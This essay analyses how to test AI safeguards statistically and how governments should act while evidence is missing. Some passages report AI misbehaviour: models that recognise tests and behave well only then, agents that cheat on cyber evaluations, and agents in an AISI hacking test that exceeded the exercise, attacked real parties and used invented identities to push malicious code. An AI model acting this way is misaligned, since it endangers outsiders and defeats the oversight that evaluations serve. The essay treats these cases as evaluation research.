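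A sample of ten can mislead, so suppose the institute tests the other 90 only if at least three of the ten work. The sample is then worth testing if there is more than about a 9% chance that the specialists' judgement is as bad as this. Given how experts did in the gym study and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, that threshold doesn't seem high.

But most of that value comes from the follow-up tests. If the institute could not afford them, the chance would have to exceed 37%. An institute with only 10 units to spend should therefore test the identity checks, the searches of usage records and the classifier, which together are worth 17.7 units, and leave the lottery until it has a larger budget.

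## What can a test show, and how long does the result hold?

An engineer could test the identity checks by trying to open a researcher's account with forged papers, the searches of usage records by planting suspicious activity to see whether a search finds it, and the classifier by sending it dangerous requests. A good result is evidence that the measure works under the conditions of that test. The institute also needs to know how well the measure would work against real attackers, and for how many months.

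### Kinds of test

The provider and the institute could learn about the classifier in five ways:

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | The classifier runs on every route into the model, with the intended threshold | Whether it recognises dangerous requests |
| Benchmark set | The share of a fixed set of requests that it blocks | How it handles requests unlike those in the set |
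| Adversarial testing | How long a particular team took to get past it | Whether somebody else could do it faster |
| Trial with human participants | How much further people get with the chatbot than without it | Whether people with harmful aims would behave the same way |
| Data from live use | How often it blocks real customers, and which attacks the provider has caught | Attacks that nobody noticed |

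A configuration check can be quick enough to repeat every day, but it finds only departures from a specification. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* attributes July's attack on Hugging Face to a previously unknown vulnerability in software that forwarded the agents' requests for code packages. If so, OpenAI's sandbox was properly implemented but inadequate, and it would probably have passed a configuration check.

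Financial auditors have a ranking of tests that helps with less technical safeguards. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing American companies' financial controls, ranks four tests by the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. For the access logs, an inspector could ask the security manager whether anyone reads them, watch a reviewer at work, inspect last month's reviews, or open a protected file and follow the record it creates. An institute that relies on questionnaires is only asking, which the standard doesn't accept as enough evidence that a control works.

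A benchmark set makes it easy to compare two classifiers, or this month's version with last month's. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may answer the opening message safely but give harmful information later, after the user has gradually changed the context. OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, which should resemble real use more closely than isolated questions.

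Adversarial testing gives stronger evidence of weakness than of strength. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same point about capabilities, noting that a system that completes a task can do at least that much but may be able to do more. Similarly, a red team that beats the classifier in six hours proves that a way through exists, but if it finds nothing in that time, there may still be one.

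The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of the institute's tests. It concludes that safeguards are improving but that every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass. Measuring how much effort a bypass takes is therefore more useful than testing whether one is possible, because the effort varies between products and may deter some attackers.

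Live data come from real users, but serious misuse is rare. Suppose the invented chatbot has 100 million conversations a year, of which 1,000 are serious misuse attempts. Staff who read 10,000 random conversations would find 0.1 attempts on average. They could learn much more about wrongful refusals. If they read 1,000 blocked requests and 300 are harmless, about 30% of the classifier's blocks are mistakes, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

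### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the institute sends the classifier 300 dangerous requests and it blocks them all. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since a classifier that misses one request in 200 would get a perfect score 22% of the time. To set an upper limit, the institute finds the failure rate *p* at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

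If a safety measure is tested 300 times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this bound. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how often the safeguard has to work. If an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions a day, a monitor with that failure rate will miss about ten of them daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the institute would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible with automated prompts but not with human attackers.

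Many decisions need far fewer trials. The specialists disagree about whether the classifier stops 90% or 50% of the attempts that get past the refusals. The institute could run 20 such attempts and pass the classifier if it stops at least 15. A classifier that stops 90% would fail this test about 1% of the time, and one that stops 50% would pass about 2% of the time. These error rates are much lower than the 10% and 20% assumed for the imperfect test that was worth 8.32 units.

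The 20 trials work well because the two possibilities are far apart. A classifier that stops 75% of attempts would pass about 62% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of how well it works. The trials also give only a rough estimate of efficacy. If the classifier stopped 18 of the 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. An institute that needs a narrower range can add trials as it goes. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

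These calculations require independent trials that represent what the safeguard will face. An engineer might write the 300 requests by making 30 versions of each of ten tricks. If all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the engineer has run only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. The 20 attempts need even more care, because each must come from someone skilled enough to get past the refusals, and attempts by 20 people who learnt the same method from the same forum would count as little more than one.

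### Attackers who adapt

The failure rate per attempt understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 100 automated attempts cost almost nothing. The provider can make retries harder by banning suspicious accounts, so the institute has to test the bans and the classifier together or at least account for both.

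Attackers also choose their requests after seeing how the safeguard responds, so these may look nothing like the test set. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, a general method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. When somebody publishes one, the classifier's failure rate could rise from 1% to nearly 100% without any change to the classifier. Running another 30,000 trials with the old requests would not help predict this rise.

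Red teams need the freedom and time to change tactics, and at least as much information about the safeguards as attackers are likely to have. Test reports should also state how much computing power an AI agent could use, because AISI found that allowing more changed agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Without that figure, a statement that an agent "could not escape" is incomplete.

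### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike a limit on data transfers, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes this problem in an agent that operates a web browser. Google built thousands of simulated websites so that the agent could act without affecting the real web, but addresses containing words such as "fake-sandbox" made the agent suspect a test. The engineers now let it visit what looks like the real address, then secretly route the connection to a local copy.

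A clean result can be almost useless if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model has no failures in 300 tests, but recognises 90% of them and always behaves perfectly when it does, only 30 of the tests provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use is then about 10% rather than 1%. If it recognises every test, running more doesn't help. Evaluators rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, and they can't safely assume it is zero, since an agent on AISI's own platform worked out the institute's name.

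Models can also spoil a test by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent finds the answer to a hacking exercise without doing the hacking, its score is a poor measure of its skill. Evaluators have to read the record of what the agent did before they trust the score, which takes far more work than counting successes.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

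Counting the hours a red team spends, instead of counting failures, deals with some of these problems. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers at Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere, shows how a hypothetical developer could use those hours to estimate harm.

The developer first sets a threshold, such as the number of deaths or the amount of damage that the assistant may be expected to add each year. Experts then identify how the assistant could exceed it. In the example, the danger comes from novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer protects the assistant with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and repairs every 24 hours.

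Specialists next write a set of requests representative of what a novice would need to ask. Each member of a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards), and plots the hours each member spends against the requests fulfilled. To avoid understating the risk, the red team should be more competent on average than the novices, have at least the same resources, and be paid large sums for succeeding. Its members should not hold shares in the company or have any other stake that might make them want to fail.

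Real bans would keep interrupting the red team's work, so the developer tells members when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open another account, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team can't try.

An "uplift model" then converts the hours into risk. It needs the number of attempts a year, the damage from each success, how long attackers are willing to work, and the chance of success after a given time. The basic formula is:

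risk = attempts a year × damage per success × average chance of success

The developer calculates this without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up attackers' time. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten attempts a year and that attackers must spend two hours getting round the safeguards for every hour of useful help:

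| Time the attacker invests | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Someone who spends three months with the protected assistant gets only one month of useful help, so they have the same 1% chance of success as someone who spends one month with the unprotected assistant. The unprotected assistant adds 0.33 successes a year (0.41 − 0.08), while the protected one adds 0.01. If the threshold is 0.05, the developer can release the protected version.

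Suppose the red team later finds a trick that halves the time spent getting round the safeguards, and the chances in the last column rise to 0.3%, 2% and 10%. The assistant would then add about 0.1 successes a year, twice the threshold. The example includes rules for how the developer handles this case after release. The red team keeps working, searches the internet for new jailbreaks and buys them from black markets if necessary. If the model forecasts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

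The researchers chose one month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices need a long time to complete an attempt, so one month was quick enough. One month would be far too slow for harms that someone could cause in a few days, and the researchers leave those as an open problem.

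The researchers acknowledge other limits, and call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that each attempt is independent, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Some of the model's assumptions are false, though the researchers think that developers can make all of them cautious. The model covers assistants that run on the developer's own servers, not models that anyone can download. It also suits a narrow danger better than a broad one, because it is hard to write a set of requests that represents every route to harm.

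Much of the evidence in the finished case is still expert judgement. The red team measures how well the safeguards work, but experts judge whether the requests are representative, how many people will try to get past them, and how much damage a success would do. The case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in use, partly because the models of the time didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. A developer would have to check that assumption again for each new model.

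### A trial that left the question open

One input to the uplift model is how much an unprotected assistant helps a novice. The most direct way to measure this is to compare novices who are given an assistant with novices who are not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in the area of biology that worries governments most.

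Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone attended throughout.

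The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but even this fell just short of statistical significance.

So few people finished that the main comparison could have detected only a very large effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it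 deserves less weight than a planned one.

The interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times. An institute that would demand stronger safeguards only if AI multiplied success fivefold could be somewhat reassured, at least for those models and tasks. One that would act on a 50% increase still wouldn't know whether to act. Before paying for a trial this large, an institute should check that the trial has enough participants to distinguish between results that would lead to different decisions.

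The trial did expose a gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but participants struggled to get accurate help with a task that required the models to recommend specific materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A benchmark would have missed these difficulties because it measures a model's answers without testing whether a beginner can use them. But AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so counting only finished work may understate how much the models helped.

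Hong and colleagues measured the risk and did not test a safeguard. Even with a precise result, the institute would have learned how much harm there is to prevent, but not how much of it a classifier prevents.

### Tests can cause harm

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that endangered outsiders. In July, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. To measure their full abilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

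AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. In its account, published in August, the institute said it had found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. The institute also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

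The runs show how easily trials stop being independent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 in which AISI tested it. But one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, so the usual margin of error around 21% would be too narrow.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By then it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs them. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic resumed its external cyber tests after several weeks, with a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a human.

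These events don't show that institutes should stop testing. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that the government had set up AISI to identify exactly this kind of new behaviour. He has a point, since the institute found the behaviour in versions of the models that the public couldn't use. But when a test finds a danger by exposing strangers to it, those strangers bear a risk that the institute's budget doesn't include.

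An institute can include the expected harm to outsiders when it decides whether to run a test. Suppose the classifier test costs 5 units and has a 2% chance of causing 200 units of harm to outsiders. The expected harm adds 4 units, which brings the total to 9, slightly more than the test is worth. Simulated websites like Google's would reduce the danger, but evaluators would have to spend time making them convincing.

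Pauses are also risky, because developers may keep building and releasing models while the tests are stopped. An institute that prepares a safer, simpler version of each dangerous test can keep part of its programme running after an incident.

### When does a result expire?

Test results, like judgements about risk, go out of date as models become more capable. When AISI tested earlier generations of models, it decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk. That decision was one cause of its incident, and the institute admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved.

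A new model is the clearest reason to test again. Refusal training is part of the model, so a result for the old model is weak evidence about its replacement. The classifier is a separate program, so its ability to recognise dangerous requests may carry over. But each request it misses could do more harm, because the new model gives better answers.

New tools can also invalidate a result. If the provider lets its chatbot run code or browse the web, dangerous instructions may arrive through a web page that the classifier never examines. Attackers get new tools as well. In October 2026, AISI reported on protein models whose developers had kept dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but the protection might not survive further training by someone else. Another AISI study from the same day tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited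 information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it used to.

A new use changes who uses a system and what harm can result. For example, the institute might test the chatbot as a homework helper, and the provider might later sell it to chemical companies. The classifier would then receive many more legitimate questions about dangerous substances, so a threshold that had caused few wrongful refusals may cause thousands. If the provider loosens the threshold to please its customers, the old efficacy figure no longer applies either.

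An incident at one organisation can cast doubt on test results at another. An SC Media commentary reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, traced several customers' disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. Anyone who had relied on results from that scenario needed to know whether their tests had used the faulty version. The commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt", a record that lets the evaluator trace what ran and under which configuration. Without one, an institute that learns of a fault three months later has to either repeat every test that might be affected or trust results that may be wrong.

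Some changes happen unannounced, so results need an expiry date as well as a list of triggers. Suppose the classifier passes the imperfect test, which lowers the probability that it is weak from 20% to about 5%. If a strong classifier has a 5% chance each month of becoming weak, perhaps because attackers find a new trick, the probability that this classifier is weak climbs back to 15% in about two months. At that level, the test is worth running again. If the monthly chance is only 1%, the institute can wait ten to eleven months before retesting.

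The monthly figure is a judgement, but the institute can improve it by recording how long earlier safeguards lasted before somebody defeated them. AISI has found that the length of the tasks leading models can complete in its cyber tests doubles every few months, so a two-year expiry date would be hard to justify for a test result on a safeguard against AI-assisted hackers. A result for an access rule that depends on a locked door might reasonably stay valid for longer.

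### How auditors reuse evidence

Financial auditors return to the same companies every year and can't repeat every test from scratch. Under the PCAOB standard, they test the controls that matter to their conclusion, such as a rule that two people must approve large payments. They don't have to test controls whose failure is unlikely to cause a serious error in the accounts. They also don't have to test redundant controls, unless redundancy is itself a goal, as it usually would be with backup safeguards for an AI system.

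The amount of evidence auditors need for each control they test depends on the control's risk. The standard defines this as the risk that the control doesn't work and that its failure would leave a serious weakness. The risk is higher if the control is complicated, requires a lot of judgement or has a history of errors, or if there has been a recent change in staff or in the kind of transactions that pass through it. Auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works, which is also a sensible rule for red-team results.

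The standard treats the age of evidence as a matter of degree. If auditors test a control in September and report on its state at the end of December, they must decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months. This depends on the control's risk, the strength of the September evidence, the time that has passed and any significant changes. For a low-risk control, asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough. By the same reasoning, an institute could renew its acceptance of the access logs after a short inquiry but should test the classifier against new attacks.

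Auditors may reduce their testing in later years if earlier results were good and little has changed. For automated controls, they can also use benchmarking, which is unrelated to AI benchmarks. The auditor tests a program thoroughly once, then confirms in later years that nobody has changed it and that the company still controls who can change it. If so, the auditor can rely on the earlier test for a time before repeating it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has rules on reusing results.

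This works in accounting because a program that adds up invoices correctly this year will add them up correctly next year. An AI classifier can stay the same and still become useless once attackers have had another year to study it. An institute could use the auditors' method to renew its implementation check of the classifier, but not to renew the 90% figure. Rules with a fixed effect, such as a cap on data transfers, are closer to the accounting case.

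Auditors also face people who adapt, since employees who commit fraud may learn what the auditor checks. Under the standard, auditors must assume that controls usually miss fraud more often than honest mistakes, and must vary their tests from year to year so that nobody can predict them. An institute has the same reason to change its methods, because a provider can tune a classifier to last year's requests and a model may learn to recognise a familiar test. But if the institute changes every request, it can't tell whether a lower score means a weaker classifier or a harder test. It could keep a secret set of old requests for comparison and write new ones for the rest of the test.

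## What should happen while the evidence is missing?

Recruiting a red team or running a trial can take months, and tests of many safeguards have not begun. Companies keep releasing AI systems in the meantime. Governments therefore have to decide whether to require a safeguard now or wait for proof that it is needed and works.

### The case for waiting

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argues that governments should go beyond existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, by which he means a new class of risk that existing policy can't handle. Others use the term for the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Casado's main reason is that rules for computer systems already apply to AI. He also thinks rules aimed at imagined dangers waste effort and can weaken security, as when governments demand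 back doors into encrypted phones.

Casado also points to past false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but companies later ran far more powerful models for years, and he thinks this had little effect on security. He found no meaningful example of faked videos influencing the 2024 US presidential election.

Waiting for evidence before restricting AI also avoids losing its benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a common argument that the benefits of AI are concrete and predictable, while the catastrophes are remote and speculative. Supporters of the precautionary principle want regulators to guard against serious dangers without waiting for proof. Critics of its strong form ask why lost benefits should count for less than possible harms. If a rule delays a useful medical tool by a year, some patients suffer, though nobody can tell which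 ones.

Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that could lose money under stricter rules. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but some of it is out of date. In 2024 he said the discussion of marginal risk was based on "research questions and hypotheticals". This is no longer true of hacking, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear, because Hong and colleagues couldn't establish in their trial whether AI helped novices.

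Some academics also oppose drastic measures but want governments to prepare. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* calls reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal" and recommends resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from harm. A later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

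### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to a standard of proof so high that it blocks the rules that would produce that evidence.

Their argument starts from the premise that existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, such as openly offensive answers, and neglect subtler kinds of bias. Many researchers have also worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them.

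A good record can also hide the danger of an unprecedented disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%, by the calculation used earlier for the classifier's 300 tests.

The next premise is that industries facing regulation gain by demanding more evidence. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements without names, beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess who said what. They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based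 AI Policy* (2024), which called for strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They say five of its 17 authors did not disclose ties to companies.

The last premise is that some rules produce evidence with little burden. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner. If a government requires companies to register their largest models and sets the size threshold badly, the main harm is some unnecessary paperwork.

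Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 such measures. These include:

- public institutes that study AI risks
- registration of the most advanced models
- risk assessments by developers and by independent outsiders
- reports on security, on incidents, and on how people use a model after release
- protection for whistleblowers
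- powers for courts to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors

Without such duties, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault could be used against the company in court.

The historical comparisons are the weakest part of this argument. They show that people have demanded evidence in bad faith, but not that everyone who demands it now is doing so. They also leave out false alarms such as the one over GPT-2. And in 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that was already strong that smoking causes cancer, so its case is different from one where people have to act without evidence.

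Distinguishing process from substance is more useful, though the two can overlap. If a company can't release a model until an outsider has assessed it, a slow assessor delays the model just as a temporary ban would. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is less reassuring for small companies, which may not have planned to do it.

Some researchers take a position between these two. They want strong evidence before governments impose costly rules, but also want governments to help produce it. Governments could require companies to publish their safety practices and test results, and protect outsiders who attack a model in good faith to find its flaws. They could agree in advance which findings would trigger which rules, so that people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Meanwhile,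 they could strengthen defences that are useful even without AI, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials.

### Who has to prove what?

People on both sides talk about the burden of proof, which can mean two different things. A government may have to prove that a safeguard works before requiring it, or a company may have to prove that its system is safe before releasing it. Suppose the provider in the invented example wants to release an AI agent, and nobody has tested the agent or the monitor meant to stop it from doing harm.

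| Burden of proof | What happens without evidence |
|---|---|
| The government must prove that the monitor works before requiring it | The provider can release the agent without a monitor |
| The provider must prove that the agent is safe before releasing it | The provider can't release the agent |

The evidence is equally poor in both cases, but the defaults are opposite. The burden of proof also affects who pays for research. If the government has to prove that the monitor works, a provider that doesn't want to install it has no reason to test it. If the provider instead has to prove that the agent is safe, it will want to run tests quickly but will have a reason to choose easy ones.

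The institute can use a different standard of evidence for each decision. If the monitor is cheap and unlikely to do harm, weak evidence is enough to justify requiring it. But until a test shows how many dangerous actions the monitor stops, the institute should not count it as a reason to think the agent is safe to release.

### Adopting a safeguard provisionally

A government can also require a safeguard for a limited time and use that time to find out whether it works. Medicine has a similar arrangement called coverage with evidence development, in which a health insurer pays for a promising treatment only if somebody collects data about it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, has run a formal version since 2005.

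The programme has often failed to produce timely answers. Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, found that Medicare had applied it to 27 treatments and tests. Medicare had judged the evidence adequate and ended the data requirement for only four of these, and had withdrawn its national coverage policy for another two. Four of the 27 had no approved study, including home oxygen for cluster headaches, which Medicare agreed in 2011 to cover only for patients in approved studies. Nobody set up a study, so patients effectively couldn't get the treatment through Medicare, and Medicare took ten years to abandon the policy.

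In *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025) counted 116 approved studies. By July 2023, 28% were complete and 49% had reported some results. The studies had produced 556 publications, and clinical guidelines cited many of them. Some of this research might have happened without the programme.

Medicare was also slow to revisit its decisions. *Evaluation of Evidence Informing Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Decision Updates* (Mooghali, Moneer and colleagues, 2024) found that Medicare had updated its decision for only ten of 26 treatments and tests, typically after about eight years. Only 24% of the publications Medicare cited in these updates came from the programme's own studies.

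European authorities rarely stop paying for a medical device once they have started. *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe* (Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues, 2021) found that authorities had confirmed or extended coverage in 22 of the 24 schemes with a known final decision. The devices may have worked, but most countries had not decided in advance what results would end coverage. *What influences the outcome of active disinvestment processes in healthcare* notes that conditional payment can give suppliers a "foot in the door", because people find it much harder to accept losing a treatment than never being offered it.

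The Dutch programme for medicines tries to prevent this by having everyone involved sign an exit plan before the first patient is treated. *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme, which also has a time limit and yearly progress checks. Only six medicines had entered or were about to enter it by April 2025, so Versteeg and colleagues could not yet say whether the data were useful.

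An institute that requires an AI monitor provisionally should therefore decide at the start who will collect the data, who will pay, and how it will respond to each result. For example, it could require the monitor for a year and have evaluators plant 100 dangerous actions in a closed test environment. It might keep the requirement if the monitor stops at least 80, drop it if the monitor stops fewer than 50, and ask for a better monitor if the number is in between. A review after eight years, as in Medicare's programme, would come far too late for AI.

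The institute also has to decide what happens if no data arrive. If the requirement lapses, a provider that dislikes the monitor can get rid of it by collecting nothing. If the requirement continues, the monitor's manufacturer has no reason to supply data quickly. The institute could instead let the provider's permission to run the agent expire unless the data arrive on time.

### Measures that cost little if the risk is small

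Some measures are worth adopting even if the danger later proves minor. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, look for such measures against the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They are unsure whether slowing this research would do more good than harm, so they recommend only measures that meet five criteria:

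- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risk proves unlikely.
- They don't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

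Fist and colleagues want Congress to require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. They also want companies to share more about the science of AI progress, but would leave this voluntary.

An example with invented numbers shows why people who disagree about a risk might support the same measure. Suppose a government can do nothing, require incident reports that help it respond sooner, or halt a line of research:

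| Choice | Total loss if the risk is small | Total loss if the risk is large |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 500 |
| Require incident reports | 1 | 300 |
| Halt the research | 100 | 100 |

Requiring reports has the lowest expected loss if the chance of a large risk is between about 0.5% and 33%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can therefore both support requiring reports. Above about 33%, halting the research has a lower expected loss, so a measure that is easy to agree on may still be too weak.

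### Severity and reversibility

If a chatbot sometimes invents a refund policy, the company can release it, count the mistakes and repay the customers. This doesn't work when the harm is permanent. Suppose a provider can release an agent now or wait a year for tests that will show whether it is dangerous. If the agent is safe, releasing it now brings an extra 30 units of benefit. But there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and would cause 200 units of harm a year.

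If the agent runs only on the provider's servers, the provider can withdraw it as soon as the tests reveal a danger. The expected harm from releasing it now is 0.05 × 200 = 10 units, less than the expected benefit of 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 units. If the provider publishes the weights instead, nobody can recall the copies, and if they stay in use for 20 years, the expected harm is 0.05 × 200 × 20 = 200 units. The provider should therefore run the agent on its own servers now and wait for the tests before publishing the weights.

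In this example, releasing the agent early on the provider's servers is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 13%. For publishing the weights, the limit is about 0.7%. If the yearly harm were ten times as large, the limit for the provider's own servers would fall to about 1.5%. A provider therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before release when the possible harm is more severe or lasting.

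Delay is also more dangerous when harm spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems, the harms of postponing regulation often multiply, while the burdens of acting early often only add up. Suppose a new kind of misuse causes 1 unit of harm in its first month, and that harm doubles every month. The total is 63 units after six months and 4,095 after a year. A safeguard with a burden of 5 units a month would total 60 over the year. If misuse of the invented chatbot instead stays at 28 units a year, the harm from waiting grows only in proportion to the delay.

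Rules can be hard to reverse too, because companies build their products around them and officials may be reluctant to give up their powers. The losses from a rule can also compound, for example if it delays a discovery that would have led to others. A government that acts early should therefore give a burdensome rule an end date, so that somebody has to make the case for renewing it.

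## How do developers, institutes and regulators choose today?

The company that builds an AI system usually decides which of its safeguards to test. California and the European Union require the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks, but mostly let them choose the safeguards. Britain's AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it. OpenAI has written at length about its choices since its agents attacked the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, so its documents show more clearly than most what a developer tests and what it accepts on expert judgement.

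### How OpenAI selects risks

OpenAI uses a checklist instead of a score to decide which risks to prepare for. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves all qualified. Five other areas did not, including nuclear weapons, AI that works on its own for long periods, and AI that undermines safeguards. OpenAI put those five on a research list while it worked out how to test for them.

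Requiring a risk to be measurable stops a company from making promises it can't check, but it also gives priority to risks that already have good tests. The attack on Hugging Face closely resembled two of the items on the research list.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, also published in July 2026, describes another gap. Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw it fail in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is a good way to find missing tests if the first failures are mild and somebody notices them.

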